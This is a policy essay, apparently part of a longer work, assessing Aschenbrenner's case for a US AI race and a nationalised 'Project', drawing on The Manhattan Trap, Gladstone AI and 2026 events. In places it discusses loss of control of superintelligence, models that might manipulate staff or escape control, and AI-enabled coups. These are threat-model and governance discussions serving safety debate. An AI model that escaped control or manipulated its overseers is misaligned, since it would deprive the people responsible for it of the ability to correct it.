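In 2026 American labs were four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead matters for safety as well as for power, because only a country that is comfortably ahead has time to stop and check that it controls what it has built. AI safety researchers, including some who accept his predicted dates, have directed much of their criticism at this fifth premise. They think a race is one of the most likely ways for people to lose control of superintelligence, whoever wins it.

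### Two months or two years

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the danger to peak during the intelligence explosion, when a lab might go from roughly human-level systems to far more capable ones within months. Methods that controlled the earlier systems might fail on the later ones. He thinks the leader might then have to "cash in" part of its lead by delaying for six months or by moving a large share of its chips to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

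A country with a two-year lead could take the six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Aschenbrenner believes a lead of months could decide a war, so he expects a country with such a short lead to race through the intelligence explosion without stopping, and its rival to do the same. Moving some chips to alignment research would slow progress without stopping it, but would still shrink the lead. If progress were proportional to the chips devoted to it, halving them for a year would also use up six months.

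By this standard, the United States did not have a healthy lead in 2026. The government's testers estimated that spring that it was eight months ahead. A six-month delay would cut the lead to two months, which is Aschenbrenner's example of a lead with no margin for safety.

The United States could widen its lead by going faster, but it would also reach the dangerous systems sooner. Suppose American labs progressed at twice the Chinese pace. They would need 16 months to stretch an eight-month lead to two years, and in that time they would make as much progress as Chinese labs make in 32 months. They would therefore reach the dangerous systems 16 months sooner than at the Chinese pace, with 16 more months of lead to use once they got there. On these figures, racing adds no time for safety work and only moves it to the end.

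Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that time at the end is more useful, because researchers would have the dangerous systems to study and automated researchers to help. That assumes the leader would actually stop and that the automated researchers could be trusted, which is what the human researchers would be trying to establish. Better security at the labs and controls on chip exports avoid this problem, since they widen the lead by slowing the rival. They make sense even for someone who rejects the rest of his plan.

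### Why he rejects a treaty

If both countries would be safer going slowly, they could agree to do so. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of such a treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand its uses, and would worry that the other side was about to cheat.

Aschenbrenner supports this with a comparison from the Cold War. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts in their nuclear arsenals, but each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few hundred more would have gained either side very little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a country that secretly built ten could threaten everyone else. Arms control specialists call such a sudden dash "breakout". Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would resemble the agreement to have none, since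 a secret crash programme lasting a few months could produce a decisive advantage. He also points to the naval treaties between the world wars, which broke down as technology changed.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his third premise, that a lead of a few months would decide a war. If it would not, a country that cheated on a treaty would gain less, so the treaty would be more stable. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power should be more hopeful about agreements than Aschenbrenner is, and should see less reason to race.

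Aschenbrenner proposes that the democracies win first and negotiate afterwards. Once it had clearly won, the United States would offer China benefits and a promise of non-interference, and China would in return accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He says the world handled nuclear weapons this way, with American military power behind the rules, and that no other path has been shown to work.

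The nuclear history fits his plan badly. The United States failed to get a non-proliferation agreement while it alone had the bomb. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union would not forgo the bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The two superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, when both had large arsenals. The treaty did a good deal to keep the bomb from other countries, but the United States did not impose it on the Soviet Union. The years in between were also extremely dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* recalls President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war.

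### The Manhattan Trap

The most systematic reply to Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), accepts most of his premises. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not argue for these assumptions. They say that anyone who favours a race needs them, and that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

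Katzke and Futerman first argue that a race could lead to war. If China knew that an American project would soon defeat its nuclear deterrent, it would have good reason to attack the project first, a fear on which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also relies. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but its electricity use, supply chains and missing researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could win, but only if the race was close, and then the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

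A larger lead reduces the danger of recklessness but increases the danger of war, which is a serious problem for the healthy lead argument. Aschenbrenner's argument requires China to be alarmed enough to justify a race, far enough behind to give America a two-year lead, and calm enough to let America finish.

It is less clear how likely China would be to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war, though the players risked nothing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less sure that it would provoke an attack. They think officials might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. They would worry more if a rival's AI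 were visibly improving itself.

The next danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is overall, but they argue that Aschenbrenner's assumptions make the danger worse. A machine that could defeat every army would be as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else if they lost control of it. To give one country such dominance, it would also have to outclass every other AI system, so its abilities would probably have to improve very fast. The faster they improved, the less time researchers would have to replace control methods that no longer worked. Aschenbrenner agrees with nearly all of this, but he thinks a lead would give researchers enough time.

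Finally, they doubt that American democracy would survive an American victory. A system that could overpower China could also overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the army, so the few people who controlled it could stage a coup fairly easily. An obedient AI would carry out illegal orders that soldiers could refuse. Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese dictator with robot police would never lose power. AI could entrench an American leader in the same way, and his main response is to hope that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers".

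### What each side would gain

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, listed here with the American one first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

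If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does.

The payoffs also show how much trust the countries would need. Let p be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even very imperfect inspections could be good enough.

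The result depends heavily on how much a country gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would put the figure high, because he thinks a country with a comfortable lead could probably avoid both war and loss of control. Game theory cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides start from different payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also takes the more hopeful view that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

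The payoffs also treat each country as a single person. Losing democracy would be terrible for most Americans, but perhaps not for the few officials or executives who controlled the superintelligence. If those people decide whether to race, they may see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, while other citizens see it as a trust dilemma.

### Inspecting a data centre

Even a country that wanted to hold back would need a way to check on its rival. Political scientists usually explain that arms control treaties are rare because an inspection has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its word, but not so much that the inspectors learn how to defeat it. This is hardest for technologies that are used throughout a country and have both civilian and military purposes.

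Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would fail, but they think a treaty against superintelligence alone could work, because building superintelligence would need the largest data centres. Satellites could spot their construction without revealing any military secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into the chips could provide further checks.

Data centres would be fairly easy to find, but by 2026 the companies had already built large ones for ordinary business. A country could break out of an agreement by changing what its existing chips were computing, which satellites could not detect. Aschenbrenner's fear of a secret crash programme is therefore poorly justified if the country has to build new clusters, but quite well justified if it can use existing ones. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were computing, which again raises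 the problem of revealing too much.

Better algorithms would also weaken a treaty over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If efficiency keeps improving by half an order of magnitude a year, a system that needs a million chips today will need 10,000 in four years and 100 in eight. A treaty might slow this by stopping research on better algorithms, but inspectors would find that even harder to check than limits on chips. A treaty that limits chips therefore looks more like a way to gain several years than a permanent solution, though that is still much longer than the six months in Aschenbrenner's example.

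### Predicting a race or starting one

Soon after the essay appeared, another group of critics used securitisation theory to object to the way Aschenbrenner describes the problem. The theory studies how people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Convention partly determines what counts as such a threat. Many people would expect a country to bomb its neighbour if a missile from there killed five people, but nobody would expect it to bomb a power station near the border whose air pollution killed ten of its people a year.

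The political scientist Nathan Sears used this theory to study how the great powers responded to dangers that threatened everyone. In his account, governments that treat such a danger as a threat to the nation seek military strength and an advantage over rivals, while those that treat it as a threat to humanity are more willing to accept limits on themselves. Sears found that governments usually failed to deal with the shared danger when the national view prevailed, as it did with the atomic bomb. They did better with the hole in the ozone layer, where the view that everyone was at risk prevailed.

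The critics placed Aschenbrenner firmly on the national side. By one count, his essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. They called the essay performative, meaning that it helps create the race it claims to predict. If officials read that superintelligence will decide which nation survives, they will fund a crash programme, and China will respond with its own.

The word count is weak evidence, since a writer trying to persuade national security officials will talk about national security. A better point is that the government would create The Project out of fear of China, then have to set that fear aside and slow down once the country had its lead. Past cases give little reason to expect that it would. In the late 1950s Americans believed they were behind in a missile race that they were actually winning. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and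 continued after its leaders learned that Germany did not have one.

Aschenbrenner's defence is that the race is coming whether or not anyone writes about it, because he expects AI's progress to alert both governments. Katzke and Futerman give an example that partly supports him. Suppose American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, with results just as bad for them. Officials who care only about national survival will build it, even if nobody has told them a frightening story. But they also need a reason to believe the 20% figure, and they could get one from what they read. By the same logic, an agreement that brought that figure below 10% would change their decision.

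Events up to late 2026 support each side on a different point. Companies raced one another for ordinary commercial reasons, as Aschenbrenner expected. The Chinese state was not visibly racing, and Rendall and colleagues think that talk of a race could push it to start. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from it, and that the United States would hardly have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China if it were determined to win.

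AI safety researchers who agreed about when AGI would arrive could still disagree about the race. One shared much of Aschenbrenner's analysis and was planning around it, but disliked the essay because it seemed written to make its own predictions come true. Another replied that the predictions were claims about the world, and that people who thought them false should explain why. *AI 2027*, a later scenario with similar dates by several forecasters, has one ending in which the leading American company keeps racing and everyone dies, and another in which it slows down in time. Some critics wanted to keep the export controls but stop treating every advance in AI as a security matter, and to concentrate on a few dangers, such as the unrestricted release of very capable models.

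### Who would spend the lead

A large lead makes superintelligence safer only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would. They write that the Trump administration has announced its intention of achieving "global AI dominance" but shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They quote the president's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A later administration might think differently, but if Aschenbrenner's dates are right, it would have little time to act.

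Anthropic is a fairer test, because its leaders take the danger seriously and believe in staying ahead. Katzke and Futerman quote its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Anthropic's 2023 safety policy also committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

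The decision is not necessarily hypocritical, because a company that stops alone will lose customers and researchers to competitors, which may be less careful. Aschenbrenner's argument implies that a company with a small lead would act this way. His critics would expect the same, since they think the leader in a race will always consider its lead too small to stop.

The episode also points to a gap in the healthy lead argument, which is that no single company holds the country's eight-month lead over China. Anthropic's closest rivals are American, so if it stopped for six months, OpenAI and Google would move ahead of it. The United States would still be just as far ahead of China, and nobody would have used any of the lead for safety. Using the lead for safety would require all the leading American labs to slow down together, which would take a law, an agreement among them or a merger. Aschenbrenner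 expects the government to bring them together in The Project, so his case for a healthy lead depends on a state takeover that he presents separately as a prediction.

### Talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 gives some evidence on whether the United States and China could agree to anything. Afterwards the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

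The White House said that both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind. But Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses the term "AI", listing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" seventh of the eight items.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge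 of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how this would work. A three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin the same day produced general language about nuclear risks but no detailed arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

The United States and China continued to compete as they held talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thought American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that and the agreement. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*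 (2026) thought the new restrictions would strain the truce.

These talks show that the two governments can discuss the dangers of AI while competing over it, but they hardly test Aschenbrenner's claim about treaties, which is that neither side would give up speed when months might be decisive. A promise to keep a person involved in launching an attack would not slow either country's research, and nobody has proposed a way to check it. A limit on training runs or a shared rule about when to stop an intelligence explosion would be a real test of his claim, but neither government has publicly proposed one. The incident channel could still be useful, because a country that suspected sabotage or lost control of a system would know whom to contact.

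Rendall and colleagues would start by having countries share what they learn about alignment, which requires no trust. Every country is worse off if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because some safety methods also make AI more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow human wishes, but it also helped turn them into products that people would pay for. Governments could more easily share ways of detecting deception or shutting a system down, which would do less to help a rival catch up.

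## The prediction that the state will take over the labs

American labs could use a lead over China for safety only if they all slowed down together, and Aschenbrenner expects the US government to be able to make them do so. His sixth premise is that the government will be running the country's effort to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks a private race to superintelligence would be intolerable, and he moves between the two claims.

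### What would count as The Project

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the takeover might be "literal nationalization", with lab researchers working for the military, but need not be. He expects "a more suave orchestration". The labs, the big cloud computing companies and the government might set up a joint venture, or the Pentagon might hire the labs much as it hires Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and builders would finish a trillion-dollar cluster in record time.

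He also expects a coalition of democracies, to which Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO its industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Companies would get the civilian uses of superintelligence back once the danger had passed, much as Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

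This is fairly specific, but elsewhere in the chapter Aschenbrenner makes a much weaker prediction, that superintelligence will "in some way" belong mainly to national security. A merger, a secure site and trillions from Congress would be unmistakable, but a few defence contracts and some pressure from officials might satisfy the looser wording, and something like that was likely for any technology with military uses. Scoring each feature separately is fairer than asking whether The Project as a whole has happened.

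Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that once officials believe superintelligence decides wars, they will not leave it to a start-up. He also makes a normative claim, that The Project is "the only sane one" of the available options. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. A government could take over the labs and run them badly, or the labs could stay private even though that was dangerous. Aschenbrenner himself calls the government's competence perhaps the most important open question. He combines the two claims when he argues that a takeover is inevitable and would be better early, because security work takes a couple of years. That advice is sensible if the forecast is right, but if it is wrong, an early start could cause a takeover that would otherwise never have happened.

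### The bomb and the power grid

Electricity counts against the descriptive claim. Modern armies can't fight without it, and factories need it to make tanks and missiles, yet the United States never ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. Private companies developed most of it and still supply most of it. Much the same is true of steel, explosives and computing. The government is only a customer for these things, and often not the largest. It protects the secrets of the B-2 bomber by guarding the blueprints and the engineers who understand them, without taking control of the steelworks.

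If AI is an input of this kind, the armed forces could buy ordinary models and combine them with secret data and software on their own premises, without taking over the industry. Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling gives this some support. He reports that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of a set of real software problems, while Devin, which adds supporting software to a model, solved between 14% and 23%. On those figures, much of the useful ability came from what a customer added.

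The analogy with electricity gets weaker as models improve, because a very capable model could write its own supporting software, leaving less for the armed forces to keep secret. A foreign spy can also steal a model by copying its weights, which has no equivalent for electricity. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of advanced chips, which governments can control as they did uranium enrichment. Governments also haven't always left electricity and other infrastructure in private hands. Britain and France nationalised their electricity companies after the Second World War, though for economic reasons, and the US government ran the country's railways from the end of 1917 until 1920.

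A bigger difficulty for the forecast is that the AI industry is already rich. By one count it has attracted more than $1 trillion of private money and employs tens of thousands of people. Millions of businesses use its products every day. The atomic bomb had no customers in 1941, and Washington could set up a project around a few physicists without taking anything valuable from shareholders.

Timing could also prevent a takeover. If AI that can do many office jobs arrived several years before AI that can do AI research, governments would see the danger and have time to take control of the chips. But if the same model can do both, officials will become alarmed around the time that several companies, and perhaps several countries, can already start an intelligence explosion. In Aschenbrenner's slower schedule, the explosion comes roughly a year after software work is automated. Congress passed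 its Covid spending within weeks, but a secure data centre takes longer than that to build.

### Security and the chain of command

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of Chinese theft alone makes a government project necessary, and he considers the discovery of spies in the labs a likely trigger for the takeover.

The original Manhattan Project is poor evidence that a government can keep such a secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A merged lab would hold every company's best methods in one place, so one spy could give away more than a spy at any single company can today. Dubach adds that a country with stolen bomb designs still needed uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which governments could control, whereas a thief can copy model weights without limit. The thief would still need chips to run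 them, so the difference is one of degree. The government could also leave the companies separate and vet their staff, guard their buildings and test their networks by attacking them. That would be less thorough than moving everyone to one site, but American weapons makers already work under similar rules.

Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive who controlled a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so he wants elected officials to control it, as they control nuclear weapons. Courts, laws and generals who would refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for over two centuries. But the special arrangements at the labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. Dubach recounts that about 700 employees threatened to resign and that Altman returned within five days.

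But a government project would concentrate the same power, as Katzke and Futerman warned. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner observes that a chief executive would not need employees to cooperate in a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. AI would also have replaced most of the people at The Project who might resist its director. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

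Merging the labs reduces the number of people who could seize power but also removes their rivals. If three labs each had an independent 10% chance of producing a would-be dictator, there would be a 27% chance that at least one did, compared with 10% for a single project. But if the three labs were of similar strength, the other two could help stop the attempt. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest if one lab gets far ahead of the rest, because then nobody outside could stop it anyway, and weaker if several stay close, as they did in 2026.

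Aschenbrenner calls his position Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who preferred institutions that had proved themselves over time. Dubach objects that Burke also distrusted sudden, radical reorganisation, and that a follower of Burke would improve the labs' governance and bring the state in slowly. Aschenbrenner could answer that there is no time to go slowly, but that depends on his forecast of when AGI will arrive.

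### Safety and the world outside

In his argument about safety, Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. A team's alignment tests look ambiguous, and it considers delaying its next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner argues that regulators who take years to agree on a standard could not deal with this, and that companies would be under commercial pressure to continue. He wants a serious chain of command to make the decision, though he admits he is "not confident" a government project would be competent.

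That doubt is reasonable. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was "playing catch-up". A merger would bring the experts into a state project, but some would leave rather than work under guard. Safety research would also lose the benefit of comparison. While the labs are separate, one can find a fault that another missed, evaluators such as METR can publish at least part of what they see, and a researcher who thinks an employer reckless can join a competitor. A secret project with no competitor would have to rely on internal criticism, which its leaders could ignore.

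The last of Aschenbrenner's four reasons is the international situation. He thinks only a government could protect data centres from attack, lead an alliance and stop other countries from building superintelligence. This is true almost by definition, since companies do not sign treaties or run air defences, but it doesn't follow that the government must also build the AI. It can protect a privately owned data centre, as it protects ports and power stations, and it can negotiate limits on chips that it doesn't own.

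The history of the Quebec Agreement is also less encouraging than he implies. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped Americans from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The British then built their own and tested it in 1952. Allies who contributed scientists and chips to The Project would have to worry that the United States would again stop sharing once it had what it needed. A government project would also look more threatening to Chinese leaders, who could no longer tell themselves that the Americans were only building products.

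### Gladstone AI's design

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, tried to work out how such a project would operate. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They mostly left open whether the government should nationalise, hire or subsidise the labs, and concentrated on practical problems any version would face.

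One of these is physical vulnerability. The Harrises toured a large data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security said that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The Harrises valued the facility at $2 billion and found that cheap additions to the building would block the simplest versions of the attack. Other weaknesses would take years to remove. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts, and one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers and keep running even when the servers are off. A project that Congress started in a hurry would have to use this equipment, so it could have weaknesses from the start.

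They therefore propose a different order of work from Aschenbrenner's national sprint. The government would first slow China down, then secure American research, and only then push towards superintelligence, because until the labs are secure, faster American progress also helps China. Everyone they consulted agreed that the project would use too much electricity to hide. They concluded that it would need an offensive intelligence unit from the first day, to disrupt Chinese projects as well as catch spies. They admit that this could provoke retaliation, but argue that a private project might provoke it too. Disrupting Chinese projects is still hard to reconcile with the stability that Aschenbrenner wants from The Project.

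The Harrises thought the Department of Energy was the most likely owner of the project because of its experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets. But most of the specialists they interviewed, some of them government officials, doubted that the government could run the project day to day, because the technology changes too fast and officials cannot hire people or move money quickly enough. Even the ordinary process for security clearances would take too long, so the Harrises suggested private background checks instead. Under their proposal, the labs would do the technical work, and the government would only provide broad supervision and oversee security, AI control and the chain of command.

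Funding is another problem. The big cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. The Harrises would let investors keep paying for better AI in exchange for a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell, perhaps divided according to each lab's value at the time of a merger. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The Harrises accept that Congress could pay for much more, but probably only after AI had shown abilities that clearly made it a weapon of mass destruction, and by then it would be too late to start a secure project. This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast that funding would follow alarm.

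The report recommends oversight modeled on nuclear weapons controls, with several people signing off on major decisions and tests of whether anyone in the chain is acting under duress. It also recommends that overseers talk directly to researchers, because lab insiders said that company policy teams filter what the government hears. Many of the report's sources are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out, so readers cannot verify some of its claims about threats. The doubts about government competence are more persuasive, because they come from people who would otherwise be expected to support such a project.

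### Brakes on a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) presents a seven-part proposal for making a government AGI project less dangerous. It takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable. The proposal covers reporting of dangerous abilities, pauses, an expert board, audits, a foreign affairs unit, research on verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to do AI research.

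The pause system is the most developed. Anyone on the technical staff could stop a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. They would do this by telling a single contact, a senior colleague who would be kept away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Whoever stopped the run would have an hour to justify the decision to the project's internal auditors and risk monitors. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the final decision resting with the board. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same contact, because the data centre would have no outside connection.

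Restarting would be harder than stopping, because the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The team would face the same test before training began, after the main training run, before staff used the model internally, and each time the model received new powers. The standard might resemble American rules for nuclear reactors, which require designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make such an argument for an AI much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

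She sees one clear advantage in a single project, which could adopt one set of limits without fear that a less careful American company would overtake it. Its leaders would still fear China, and she acknowledges that this might tempt them to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. Giving junior staff the power to stop a run also makes sabotage easier. She considers letting them only request a pause, which would protect better against spies but might be too slow if a system were escaping control.

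She also explains how a president might create such a project under existing law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. The government might use the first power to make a lab work for it and the second to direct chips and data centres to the project. If that left too few chips for anyone else to train a frontier model, the government would in effect have banned private competitors without buying or seizing any company.

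Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the law appears to allow this, but she notes that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court set a precedent by ruling that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A president who used the Defense Production Act could cite it as that authority, but the companies could argue that Congress never meant it to create a monopoly on AI.

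### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first real test of who controls a frontier model came in early 2026, in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the armed forces would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either, but insisted on the right to use models "for all lawful purposes". Bond and Brumfiel (2026) report in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* that the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to give way or risk losing a contract worth up to $200 million. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also warned that he could use the Defense Production Act.

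Anthropic refused to give up its red lines, and President Trump ordered an end to its federal contracts. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon a few hours later. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that an enemy might use to harm the armed forces. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's red lines, and he admitted the timing of the deal looked bad.

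The dispute fits part of Aschenbrenner's argument very well because, as he predicted, officials refused to let a private company decide how the armed forces could use its technology. But their threat to use the Defense Production Act, which is for companies the country cannot do without, was hard to reconcile with their threat to blacklist the company as untrustworthy. The government also ended up pushing a leading lab out, which is the opposite of a merger.

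It also showed a weakness in the comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Lockheed depends on the US government for most of its revenue. Even if the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the whole $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 0.25% of the company's annual revenue by October 2026. But military spending on AI is growing quickly. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026) puts the Pentagon's AI budget for fiscal year 2026 at $13.4 billion, up from $1.8 billion a year earlier.

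The dispute set off a public discussion of nationalisation. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, who warned Silicon Valley that the state would take its technology if it both took away white-collar jobs and let down the military. Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Stocktwits' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Department Of War Blacklisting Anthropic* reports that he nevertheless thought nationalisation unlikely and considered a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important". Such a partnership might be quite close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. Futurism quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who worried that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation.

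These remarks show that Aschenbrenner's idea had become respectable, but the executives had their own reasons for making them. Karp's company sells to the military, and Altman was defending a contract he had just signed.

### Shares, export controls and a voluntary framework

By the summer, politicians were also talking about ownership. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 5 June Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Anthropic stayed out of the plan. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy. Adam Thierer objected on principle in R Street Institute's *The United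 States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every revolution in communications technology leads to calls for political control, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth.

A government shareholding differs from The Project. A government with a tenth of the shares would get a tenth of any dividends but might have no say over what a lab trained or when it stopped. Several of the later calls for full nationalisation also had little to do with beating China. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, wanted models that served democratic values instead of profits, but proposed nationalisation only if investors lost faith in the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should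 not control. That is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command, although it comes from the political left.

The administration gained more practical control through rules about releasing models. In June Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it was not intended to create licences. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

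This was probably the strongest sign in 2026 that the government could control a frontier lab, and it required no merger, money from Congress or shares. But the power was much narrower than Aschenbrenner predicted, because officials could stop a company from selling a model but were not directing its research. A lab could still use the model internally to build the next one, which is what worries him most.

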